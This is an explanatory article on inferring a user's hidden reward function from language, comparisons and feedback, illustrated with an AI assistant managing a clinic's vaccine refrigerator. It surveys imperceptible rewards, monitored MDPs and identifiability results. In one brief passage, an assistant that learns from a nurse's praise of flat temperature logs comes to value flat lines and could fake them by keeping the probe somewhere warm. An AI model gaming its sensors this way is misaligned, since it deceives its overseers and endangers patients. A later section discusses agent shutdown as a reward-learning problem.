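# Learning a user's hidden reward function from natural-language annotations and feedback

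## The problem and its basic concepts

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some measure of how good different outcomes are for that person. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, uses a *reward function* as this measure. The function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each combination of state and action, based on how good it is for the user. Users do not have such a function written down, and programmers who write one for them tend to leave something out. Reward learning is the study of how a system can infer the function from evidence. Much of the field uses demonstrations and ratings, but another line of work uses ordinary language, such as comments, corrections, descriptions, reasons, and answers to the system's questions.

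### A refrigerator of vaccine

Suppose a clinic lets an AI assistant manage its vaccine refrigerator. The assistant can set the thermostat, rearrange the shelves, order stock, discard vials, send a vial to a laboratory, and exchange messages with the user, who is the nurse in charge. The nurse wants usable vaccine, meaning vaccine that has kept its potency, or ability to produce immunity.

A single exposure to 0 °C or below can destroy a vaccine's potency, according to CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2024), the US public health agency's manual for clinics. Lost potency cannot be restored, and a vaccine that has been frozen may still look normal. *Effectiveness of the online-eLearning program KeepCoool at improving the vaccine cold chain* cites a review that found freezing temperatures in a third of vaccine refrigerators across ten wealthier countries.

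A thermometer only partly helps to confirm that a vaccine refrigerator stays between 2 and 8 °C. Objio, Morelli and Trimble (2021) note in *Vaccine Storage and Handling* that standard thermometers tend to reflect the temperature of the air rather than the vaccine, and that monitoring devices drift with age. Even a device that meets the recommended accuracy can be off by half a degree, so a reading of 0.0 °C doesn't rule out freezing for some hepatitis B vaccines, which freeze at −0.5 °C. Some vials carry a label that changes colour after too much heat, but there was still no equivalent for freezing when *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal* appeared in 2024.

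A laboratory can measure a vaccine's potency, but Arman, Magri and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring vaccine cold chain integrity*, describe the standard tests as complex, expensive and slow. In their own test, they infected cultured cells with dilutions of a vaccine and counted the infected cells two days later. A vial tested this way can no longer be given to a patient. The example simplifies the real situation a little, because benchtop NMR machines, which measure how the water in a sample responds to a magnetic field, can detect past freezing without opening the vial. In *Multiplatform Benchtop NMR Interlaboratory Study of Model Liquid Dosage Forms*, every participating laboratory measured a change of at least 10% after freezing in samples of two aluminium compounds that many vaccines contain. The clinic in the example has no such machine.

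### States, beliefs and regret

The *state* is the full condition of the relevant part of the world: the temperature and potency of the liquid in each vial, the stock, and the week's appointments. An *action* is anything the assistant can do. An *observation* is information the assistant receives, such as a thermometer reading, a laboratory result or a message from the nurse. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the assistant has observed so far.

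A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that once the current state is fixed, earlier history doesn't affect those probabilities. The agent sees the state in a plain MDP, but in a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, it sees only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. The refrigerator clearly faces a POMDP. Textbook agents also perceive their reward at every step. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* drops that assumption and considers agents that can only estimate the reward through some experiment, possibly a costly one. The assumption also fails in the clinic, since no signal reaches the refrigerator when a child becomes immune.

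An agent that cannot see the state has to work with probabilities. Suppose the assistant's *prior*, its belief before the evidence, is a 10% chance that a box of ten vaccine vials froze overnight. The thermometer then shows a reading below zero. Such a reading occurs 80% of the time when the vaccine has frozen and 20% of the time when it has not, because air cools faster than liquid. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each case by the probability of the reading in that case, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for frozen and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for not frozen. The *posterior*, the belief after the evidence, is therefore a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, chance that the vaccine froze.

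What the assistant should do with a 31% chance of a ruined box depends on what the nurse cares about. Let a potent dose given to a patient count +1, a discarded vial 0, and a useless dose that everyone takes for protection −c. The nurse has some value of c in mind, at least implicitly. Assume that all ten vials share the same fate and that the laboratory test is never wrong and costs only the vial. The expected rewards are then:

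| Action | If c = 0.1 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Give out all ten vials | 6.6 | −8.5 |
| Discard all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Test one, then give out or discard the other nine | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The assistant should give out the box if c is below 0.225 and use a vial for the test if c is above 0.225. The thermometer is irrelevant to which column applies.

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with an agent that knew from the start what the learner had to find out. If c is 5 and the assistant gives out the box on a guess of 0.1, its expected regret is 14.7 points relative to an agent that knew c. An agent that also knew the potency would skip the test and expect 6.9, so regret depends on how much the comparison agent knows. In Kosoy's version, that agent knows the true environment.

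### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences turn into actions. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In our example, the assistant might see the nurse throw out a box after a reading of −1 °C, without sending a vial for testing. If the nurse also thinks the chance of damage is about 31% and has no time for a test, the action suggests a high c. If the nurse trusts the reading and is certain the box is ruined, throwing it out makes sense for any c above zero. What the assistant can infer about c therefore depends on what it assumes the nurse believes.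 Joar Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that every behavioural model will be somewhat wrong, because the real relation between preferences and behaviour is so complex. It is therefore important to know how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, starts from judgements. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred outputs higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well. The usual assumption is that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends on the difference in reward:

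$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

In other words, people judge by their true reward function, apart from some random noise. Comparisons and ratings usually take less effort than demonstrations, but learning from them can still require a great many, as *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025), a researcher's post, notes that most RLHF work aims at general human values and calls for a further phase aimed at the individual user. The vaccine assistant needs that phase because an average c across all nurses may suit nobody in this clinic.

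Demonstrations and ratings don't include the user's reasons. Suppose the nurse prefers last week's handling of the refrigerator to this week's. The two weeks differ in temperature, stock, waste and the number of messages the assistant sent, and the preference could be about any of them. Adding "because you let the back shelf freeze" shows that it is about temperature. The method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the user's stated reason to the comparison and converts the reason into a vector with a language model's encoder.

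A sentence can also be about events that have not happened ("if the power fails, save the measles vaccine first") or that the assistant cannot sense ("the delivery van broke down on Saturday"). Some sentences express no preference. For example, "That thermometer reads two degrees low" should change the assistant's beliefs about the refrigerator but not its estimate of c.

Language is much worse at conveying exact trade-offs. "I really don't want anyone to get a useless dose" is consistent with a c of 3 or 30. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore uses language and demonstrations to learn different parts of the reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the state. The user's verbal corrections determine which features are in the sum, and demonstrations determine the weights.

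### Who fails to observe what

The AI does not observe the reward function. In the example, this means it does not observe c, and a better thermometer would not help. Skalse points out that reward functions are not directly observable in any type of data, so every method must assume a link between the reward and what people do or say. If the assumed link is wrong, more evidence may only make the AI more confident in the wrong value.

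The AI may also fail to observe the state. Even if an assistant knew c to three decimal places, it would still not know whether the box froze. Sensing and experiments can help, but they use up vials and take days, and Kosoy shows that for some rewards no experiment helps.

The user may also fail to observe the state, in which case their feedback reflects what they believe about it. For example, a nurse might write "great job" because the temperature log shows a flat line at 5 °C, even though the vials next to the cooling vent may have frozen. An assistant that treats this praise as evidence about the vaccine will learn to value flat lines, which it could produce by keeping the probe somewhere warm.

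Whether the nurse or the assistant knows more depends on the case. The nurse may know about a weekend power cut that the assistant's records don't show, in which case the assistant should ask. The assistant may have 3 a.m. readings that the nurse never opened, and should show them before asking for the nurse's judgment. Neither knows the potency, and they can't determine it by talking to each other.

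### Three uses of language

The most familiar use of language here is to comment on behaviour. The user may praise or blame the assistant, say what it should have done instead, or point to a feature they like or dislike. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) calls these evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback. A *user annotation* is a comment of this kind attached to a particular behaviour or outcome. To interpret "not like that again", for example, the assistant has to know what "that" refers to.

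A user can also describe what they want before the assistant acts: "Never give a child a dose that may have frozen, even if we run short." *How to talk so AI will learn* treats a description like this as information about the reward function, and an instruction like "discard box 12" as information about the policy. It finds that the better choice depends on how much the agent does on its own.

Language models can turn a description into a reward fairly directly. One method is to have the model write the reward function as code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of Eureka, which also has the model revise the code using training summaries. The code then defines success, whereas other methods use the words only as a signal to learn from. In another method, used by the EARS system in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the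 language model reads the description and makes the comparisons that a person would otherwise make. EARS produced rewards closer to the true reward than direct prompting did in nearly every setting, though it did worse in one traffic task and needed far more output from the language model. The researchers wrote the descriptions from the true reward function, so the result mostly shows how well the method converts a good description, and a busy user might leave out something important.

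In the remaining use, the AI writes the annotations. In *dialogic reinforcement learning*, which Kosoy proposed, the AI asks the user formal questions and attaches a natural-language explanation, the *question annotation*, to each. A formal question about c might come with the annotation "How many good doses would you throw away to avoid injecting one useless one?" If the nurse pictures doses that were about to expire anyway, the number they give will be honest but will answer a different question from the formal one.

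### From utterance to action

In each of these uses, the user's words affect the patients through the same steps. The AI interprets the user's utterance, estimates the reward from that interpretation, and acts on the estimate. When the AI asks a question, the utterance is the user's answer, which the user gives after interpreting the AI's explanation.

The remark "Don't cut it so fine with the hepatitis B" could be about the number of vials in stock, the days left before expiry or the margin above freezing. Interpretation means choosing among these meanings, and part of it is *grounding*, which links the words to variables in the assistant's model of the refrigerator.

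The assistant next updates its estimate of the reward function, and the same interpretation can support a large change or a small one. A complaint from a nurse who writes once a month probably means more than one from a nurse who complains daily. To judge how much to change the estimate, the assistant needs a *speaker model*, an assumption about how likely a user with a given reward function is to say each thing.

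The assistant then acts on its estimate of the reward function, but the size of the numerical error in that estimate can be a poor guide to how well the assistant will do. Skalse notes that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart numerically and still rank all policies the same way, or be arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite ways. Multiplying every reward in the clinic by a thousand does not change the best policy. But if a good dose counts +0.001 and a useless one −0.001, swapping the signs hardly changes the numbers and makes the best policy the worst.

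The action also affects what the nurse sees next, and so what the nurse will say. An assistant that takes the hepatitis B remark to be about stock will order more, which will crowd the shelves and push the older boxes back towards the cooling vent, where they are most likely to freeze.

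## When a reward on unobserved states can be learned

The clinic's assistant can give up one vial for laboratory testing to learn whether a box of vaccine froze. If it had no laboratory and no news of the patients, it could store vaccine for years without learning whether it was storing it well. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) distinguishes rewards that are only hard to see from rewards that no agent could ever learn, and shows how quickly an agent can learn the first kind.

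### Two shelves and one message

Kosoy's Example 1 has three states, two actions and only one possible observation. In a clinic version, a box of vaccine arrives every morning and the assistant puts it on the upper or lower shelf. One shelf is safe and the other freezes the vaccine, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. Every evening a courier takes the box away and the assistant receives the same message, "collected", whether or not the vaccine was ruined. The reward is 1 for a potent box, 0 for a ruined box and 1/2 for the state before the first delivery.

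The assistant knows this reward function exactly, and it can't do lasting damage, since each choice affects only one day's box. But the two hypotheses call for opposite actions, and the assistant never learns which is true because "collected" is equally likely under both.

To put a number on the loss, let a reward n days ahead count γⁿ times as much as one today, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. If the assistant begins with even odds on the two shelves, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 each day, for a total of 1/(2(1−γ)). An agent that knew the safe shelf would collect 1/2 at the start and 1 on every later day. The difference is the regret:

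$$\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)-\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99, the informed agent collects 99.5 and the assistant 50, so the regret is 49.5. More time doesn't help, because the average loss per day approaches half a box as γ approaches 1. In a learnable problem, it would shrink towards zero.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the assistant has observed, preserves every policy's expected total reward but changes its regret. The expected total stays the same because averaging the estimates over all possible observations gives the average of the rewards themselves. In the clinic, the estimate is 1/2 every day no matter what anyone does. Even a comparison agent that knows the safe shelf therefore collects 1/2 a day, and the assistant has zero regret even if it ruins half the vaccine. In Kosoy's words, the comparison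 agent "still pretends not to know the true environment" when it computes the reward. The substitution also makes the reward function more complicated, which can make learning require much more computation.

### States defined by experiments

In the example of the two shelves, nothing the assistant could do would produce evidence about the reward. Kosoy contrasts this with Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to fight malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but someone could measure it. She would be in the assistant's position if the money were for a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition had no observable effects.

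Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations, for every course of action the agent might take. If two states give the same probabilities whatever the agent does, they are one instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the two-shelf clinic, "potent" and "ruined" are the same instrumental state. The definition uses only actions and observations, so it doesn't depend on the concepts in the agent's model of the world.

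An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous affine function on these states. Continuity means that observations far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference. A function R is affine if the reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards:

$$R(p\,\theta+(1-p)\,\theta')=p\,R(\theta)+(1-p)\,R(\theta')$$

Here θ and θ′ are instrumental states and p is a probability. For example, suppose the assistant has one vial, and the laboratory can test it for potency or contamination, but either test uses up the whole vial. The instrumental state is then a pair of numbers, the chance of passing each test, and the possible states fill a square. Half of one supplier's vials are both potent and clean, and the other half are neither. Half of a second supplier's vials are potent but contaminated, and the other half are clean but not potent. A vial from either supplier has a 50% chance of passing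 whichever test the assistant picks, so both suppliers correspond to the centre of the square.

A nurse who gives 1 point for a vial that is potent and clean, and 0 otherwise, values the first supplier's vials at 1/2 on average and the second's at 0. No experiment on a single vial can reveal that difference. This reward isn't affine, so Kosoy's definition excludes it. The general argument for requiring an affine reward is that an agent can't distinguish a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery over them, and standard utility theory values a lottery at its expected value. Any other value for the mixture would depend on something unobservable. If the laboratory could run both tests on the same vial, the set of instrumental states would be larger, and the nurse's reward would be affine on it.

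A reward of 0.8 for potency plus 0.2 for cleanliness is affine even when the vial allows only one test. The assistant can estimate it by running the potency test with probability 80% and the contamination test with probability 20%, and scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, because the average score equals the reward.

Theorem 1 in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* generalises this. For every instrumental reward function R with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment π that is certain to end eventually, and a bounded score r for the record h of what happened, such that

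$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}[\,r(h)\,]$$

where μ is the instrumental state at the start. In the other direction, every such experiment with a bounded score defines a continuous affine function. The reward is therefore instrumental exactly when some experiment estimates it without bias. A single run may be wildly off, since the score can range from −2 to 2. The estimate is also of the state in which the experiment began, which may no longer exist when it ends. Kosoy imagines a machine that shapes paperclips inside a closed box, where opening the shutter reveals the metal but also sets off the machinery that ruins it.

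### The price of experimenting

Testing a vial's potency uses up the vaccine, so an assistant that tested every vial would have none left. Theorem 2 bounds the regret of an agent that must divide its time between experiments and useful work.

The theorem covers agents that see which state they are in but don't know what that state means for the reward. Kosoy's illustration is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of, but it has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. The numbers of states and actions are finite. The agent starts with a prior over how the world responds to its actions, and it already has a reward experiment whose expected length is bounded. The bound is

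$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\;\frac{\mathcal R(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_{MB}+1)(D_{RVO}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\;\le\;C$$

where 𝓡(γ) is the expected regret averaged per step, and C is a fixed constant. The experiment takes at most t_est steps on average. The quantity τ is the largest amount of total reward that can depend on where the agent starts, and it is finite only if the agent can recover from every mistake. The two D terms measure how varied the possible reward functions are.

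The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the agent learns. Ignoring the logarithm, planning a thousand times further ahead reduces the bound on loss per step by a factor of about ten. If the reward were directly visible, the corresponding bound would have a square root and would fall by a factor of about thirty.

In the proof, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and, for an episode of random length, acts as if it were true. It then runs the reward experiment once and samples again. Longer episodes leave more time for useful work but slow learning. The best average length increases with the horizon, so a more patient agent experiments less often.

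The clinic falls outside Theorem 2 because the assistant doesn't see the state of the vaccine, and Kosoy left partially observable environments for later work. The bound is also asymptotic, and before the limit, a second term that depends on the environment's complexity may matter more. Finally, the agent in the theorem knows what makes a state good, just as the robot knows to sort by weight, so the theorem would help the assistant with potency but not with c, the harm the nurse attaches to one useless dose.

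### Memory, traps and shutdown

Some rewards depend on the past as well as on the present state. Suppose the nurse wants the last measles doses to go to the families who were promised them on Monday. If the assistant deletes Monday's messages, no test of the vaccine will recover the names. Kosoy calls such rewards *semi-instrumental*, because an agent can estimate them by experiment only if it remembers the relevant history. For any policy and any prior, there is a semi-instrumental reward that makes the policy optimal, so being optimal for such a reward is not evidence of intelligence.

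The regret bound also assumes no *traps*, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo. If the assistant throws away the only supply of a discontinued vaccine, learning afterwards that it was potent won't help. Kosoy suggests combining instrumental rewards with *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which an agent can hand a decision to an advisor who knows about the traps but doesn't need to know the best policy. Kosoy considers a regret bound for the combination plausible but doesn't prove one.

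The agent's own shutdown is usually a trap too, and it creates a further problem. In a power cut, the assistant might best protect the vaccine by switching itself off and leaving the backup battery to the refrigerator. But if the assistant observes nothing after shutdown, saved vaccine and spoiled vaccine are the same instrumental state to it and must have the same reward, so it can't prefer a shutdown that saves the vaccine to one that doesn't. One could model the assistant as a ghost that can keep watching the room but can't act, but Kosoy calls this fragile. The proposal with an advisor would allow rewards after shutdown to differ, and the assistant would then cooperate with a shutdown when the advisor's decisions favour it.

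### Rewards that appear only sometimes

In *monitored Markov decision processes*, the agent always sees the state but only sometimes sees the reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a household robot whose owner gives it feedback only when the owner is home. Every action has a reward, but a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the robot sees it. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and the robot may be able to influence them, for example by asking for attention. When the monitor hides the reward, the robot receives a blank instead of a number.

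An agent that treats blank rewards as zeros can mistake a route that loses points for one that gains them. In the paper's smallest example, the agent can go back and forth along one route for rewards of +1 and −1, or along another for +2 and −10, and it can choose at each step whether to see the reward. If blanks count as zero, it will choose to see the +2 but not the −10, and will conclude that the second route earns 2 points per round trip when it loses 8. In tests on three small grid worlds, an agent of this kind walked unmonitored over cells that each carried a 10-point penalty. Another agent skipped learning whenever the reward was blank, and in two of the worlds it ended up asking for monitoring at every step. Only one method found the best policy in all three worlds. It recorded the average reward it had seen for each state and action, and used those averages to fill in the blanks.

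Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can get from any state of the environment and monitor to any other, can see every reward at least some of the time, and has a monitor that shows either the true reward or a blank. Their agent needs to know less in advance than Kosoy's because the monitor supplies the reward value directly. Kosoy's agent has to know what to test for, but it can use any observation and spend many steps on the test.

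Exploration is harder in these problems than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a common strategy is to assume that anything untried might be excellent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a small coin is nearby, a large one is further away, and the agent can see their values only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent expects as much from the small coin as from the large one, so it takes the small coin. It never presses the button because doing so seems a waste of time.

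Some rewards may never be visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) designed an algorithm for this case. It assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, but sets aside some episodes to try to see it. They proved a limit on how long the algorithm can fall noticeably short of the best worst-case policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. For a simpler class of problems, they also showed that essentially no method can avoid this factor. The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. This caution would keep the clinic's assistant from using an untested storage method when it has a proven one, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose between the two shelves, since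 the worst case is the same for both.

Another approach is to guess unseen rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated plant-watering robot that received feedback only in the left half of a room. A neural network learned to predict the rewards, and the robot watered the plants on the right nearly as well. Formally the problem is unsolvable, because no feedback could show that the plants on the right need water. The robot succeeded because the network treated both sides alike and the researchers had made them alike. When they put cacti on the right, where watering one lost a point, the robot watered those at a similar rate.

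The researchers trained 500 reward models, repeatedly drew random samples of ten, and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic model in each sample. This time the robot already had information about cacti but encountered plants it had never seen. The original policy watered one of these new types about four times per episode. The cautious policy cut that to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants slightly more. This makes the robot less likely to harm an unfamiliar plant, but it still can't determine whether the plant needs water.

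### What behaviour leaves open

The nurse's behaviour is one source of evidence about c. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what an unlimited amount of such evidence would reveal. They treat each type of evidence as a function f of the true reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that evidence can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity is harmless if R₁ and R₂ lead to the same decisions in the task the assistant will use the reward for.

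If a perfectly rational nurse always sends a vial to the laboratory when there is a 31% chance that the box froze, the assistant can infer only that c is above 0.225, as the table in the previous section implies. That is enough if every box carries the same risk. But if the clinic buys a better refrigerator and the risk falls to 5%, giving out the box without a test is best if c is below 1.9, so the best action differs between a c of 1 and a c of 5.

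Someone who usually chooses the better action reveals more about the reward than someone who always does. If the nurse follows the Boltzmann model, the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one action is than the other. Under the comparison formula from the previous section, the nurse would prefer discarding a dose to injecting a useless one 52.5% of the time if c is 0.1, and 99.3% of the time if c is 5. A nurse who never made mistakes would choose the same way in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Error-free comparisons leave at least the reward's scale undetermined, and sometimes much more. Choices between gambles can also show how much risk of injecting a useless dose the nurse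 would accept to save a good one.

Rewards that fit all the behaviour in one environment can give completely different values in another. Suppose the back shelf of the old refrigerator freezes vaccine 10% of the time, and the nurse's reward for using it is +1 if the vaccine survives and −5 if it freezes. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. A reward of 0 for survival and +4 for freezing has the same expected value, so both fit the nurse's behaviour equally well. In a refrigerator where the back shelf freezes vaccine half the time, the first reward has an expected value of −2 and the second +2. Skalse and colleagues show that, for many types of evidence, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. This result assumes the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. Evidence from several environments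 can reduce the ambiguity.

These results assume that the assistant has the right model of how the nurse makes decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows which errors in that model a learner can tolerate.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where the assistant must also learn the decision model. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, at least one planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

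Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't reveal what they want. Suppose the nurse throws out every box that reads below zero. The nurse may want to protect patients and usually act sensibly, with some biases. But the nurse might also want nothing and act out of habit, or value each action for its own sake and plan perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations of these last two types are close to the simplest possible, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them. They argue informally that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer.

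They also prove that reversing both parts of an explanation hardly changes its length. If a nurse's behaviour can be explained by wanting to protect patients and planning fairly well, it can also be explained by wanting to harm them and planning equally badly. Watching the nurse in more environments may not show which explanation is right, since both can make the same predictions everywhere. The proofs require a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

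### A user's answer as the missing experiment

Kosoy studied imperceptible rewards partly because asking people questions can reveal the reward but is too burdensome to do constantly. Theorem 1 does not rule out learning the reward this way. Asking is an action and the reply is an observation, so a conversation that is certain to end can serve as an experiment.

The two-shelf problem becomes learnable if the nurse later hears how each box turned out and the assistant can ask whether yesterday's vaccine was good. Suppose the nurse's answer is right 80% of the time. If "yes" scores 4/3 and "no" scores −1/3, the average score is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 for a potent box and 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0 for a ruined one, so the scores are unbiased. If the errors are independent, three "yes" answers in a row about the upper shelf raise the probability that it is the safe one from 50% to 98.5%.

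This only works if the nurse's answers depend on what happened to the vaccine. A nurse who knows no more than the assistant would say "yes" equally often about both shelves. The assistant also has to know something about how often the nurse is wrong. If the nurse were right only 20% of the time, the same three answers would point to the lower shelf. A mostly accurate nurse with a safe upper shelf and a mostly inaccurate nurse with a safe lower shelf produce the same answers, which is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation. More questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases. The assistant could check the nurse's answers against a few laboratory results, or assume that the nurse is right more often than wrong, which is enough to identify the safe shelf even without the 80% figure.

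The conditions that Parisi and colleagues place on a monitor carry over fairly directly. The nurse has to sometimes answer questions about every relevant kind of outcome, and the assistant can't treat a missing answer as approval. Their truthfulness condition is stricter than necessary here, since the assistant can correct for errors if it knows how common they are. But that correction fails if the assistant's behaviour changes the error rate, for example if the nurse tires of its questions and starts saying "yes" to everything.

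No laboratory test can measure c, so the nurse's answers and actions are the only evidence for it. One can treat c as part of the hidden state and ask whether it affects anything observable. If two nurses with different values of c would answer every question and act in every situation identically, they are the same instrumental state, and an instrumental reward function must assign them the same reward. Someone still has to decide which value of c goes with which pattern of answers. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and in practice it is a speaker model.

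The assistant could ask the nurse which of their own choices were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements aren't stable. They cite research in which question order changed the values people reported. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

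But the assistant may not need an exact value. Suppose it asks how many good doses the nurse would throw away to avoid injecting one useless dose, and the nurse says ten. If the box has a 31% chance of having frozen, testing a vial would still be the right decision even if the nurse had exaggerated fortyfold. If the chance is 5%, testing would be the wrong decision if the nurse had exaggerated more than about fivefold.

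## Inferring a reward from what a user says

A busy nurse is more likely to say "Don't throw that box out" than to state how many good doses one useless dose is worth. The assistant can still learn about c from the remark if it has some idea of what nurses with different values of c tend to say. For a reward function r and an utterance u, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(u\mid r')\,P(r')}$$

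P(r) is the prior, and the speaker model supplies the probabilities P(u | r). Only the ratios between these probabilities matter. If a nurse with a c of 5 is ten times as likely to make some remark as a nurse with a c of 0.1, hearing it multiplies the odds of 5 over 0.1 by ten, however rare the remark is. These probabilities are hard to specify because there is no existing record of how often nurses with different values of c make each remark.

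### Speech as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive these probabilities by assuming that every human input is a choice from a set of options, and that people tend to choose the option that serves their reward function. Applying this to a new kind of input requires a set of options and a mapping, which they call grounding, from each option to the robot's behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. Switching it off maps to the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone maps to whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can infer that the person prefers it stopping to what it was about to do.

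With language, the options are all the things the user might have said, and each one maps to the behaviours that are consistent with it. If G(u) is the set of actions that u allows, all equally likely, the speaker model is

$$P(u\mid r)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim G(u)}[r(a)]\right)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim G(u')}[r(a)]\right)}$$

The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the best sentence to say. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best one. This is the Boltzmann model from the first section, applied to sentences.

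The sum in the denominator includes the things the user could have said but didn't. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but as Jeon and colleagues point out, someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that. They show that their formula for language is equivalent to the *rational speech acts* model, a standard account of pragmatic inference in cognitive science. In that model, a *literal listener* takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words for their effect on the literal listener, and a *pragmatic listener* infers from the words what the speaker had in mind. This explains why "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left. The sentence is literally true of someone who ate them all, but that person would have said "all".

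The same approach covers other kinds of feedback. People tend to praise and blame a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a reprimand as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. If the nurse's inputs are independent given c, the assistant can multiply their probabilities to combine a remark on Monday with a discarded box on Tuesday.

### One box and three sentences

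Suppose the box of ten vials has a 31% chance of having frozen, and the nurse's c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5. The expected rewards from the first section were 6.2 for testing a vial, 0 for discarding the box, and, for giving it all out, 6.6 if c is 0.1 or −8.5 if c is 5. The nurse chooses among three sentences, and β is 1. The literal listener picks at random among the actions that the sentence allows.

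| The nurse says | Allowed actions | Expected reward, c = 0.1 | Expected reward, c = 5 | Chance of saying it, c = 0.1 | Chance of saying it, c = 5 | Posterior for c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Test a vial first" | Test | 6.2 | 6.2 | 44.1% | 95.6% | 68.4% |
| "Don't throw that box out" | Give out, test | 6.4 | −1.15 | 53.9% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| "Don't use that box untested" | Discard, test | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 68.4% |

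In the second row, if c is 0.1, the literal listener's two possible actions earn 6.6 and 6.2, which average 6.4. The exponentials of the three expected rewards are 493, 602 and 22, which sum to 1,117, so the nurse says "Don't throw that box out" with probability 602/1,117, or 53.9%. If c is 5, the average of −8.5 and 6.2 is −1.15. The exponentials are then 493, 0.32 and 22, and the probability is 0.32/515, or 0.06%. With even prior odds, the posterior for c = 5 is 0.06/(0.06 + 53.9), or about 0.1%.

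Taken literally, "Don't throw that box out" gives no information about c, because discarding the box without a test is a bad idea whether c is 0.1 or 5. The pragmatic listener still becomes almost certain that c is 0.1, because a nurse with a c of 5 would not risk a sentence that allows the assistant to give the box out untested.

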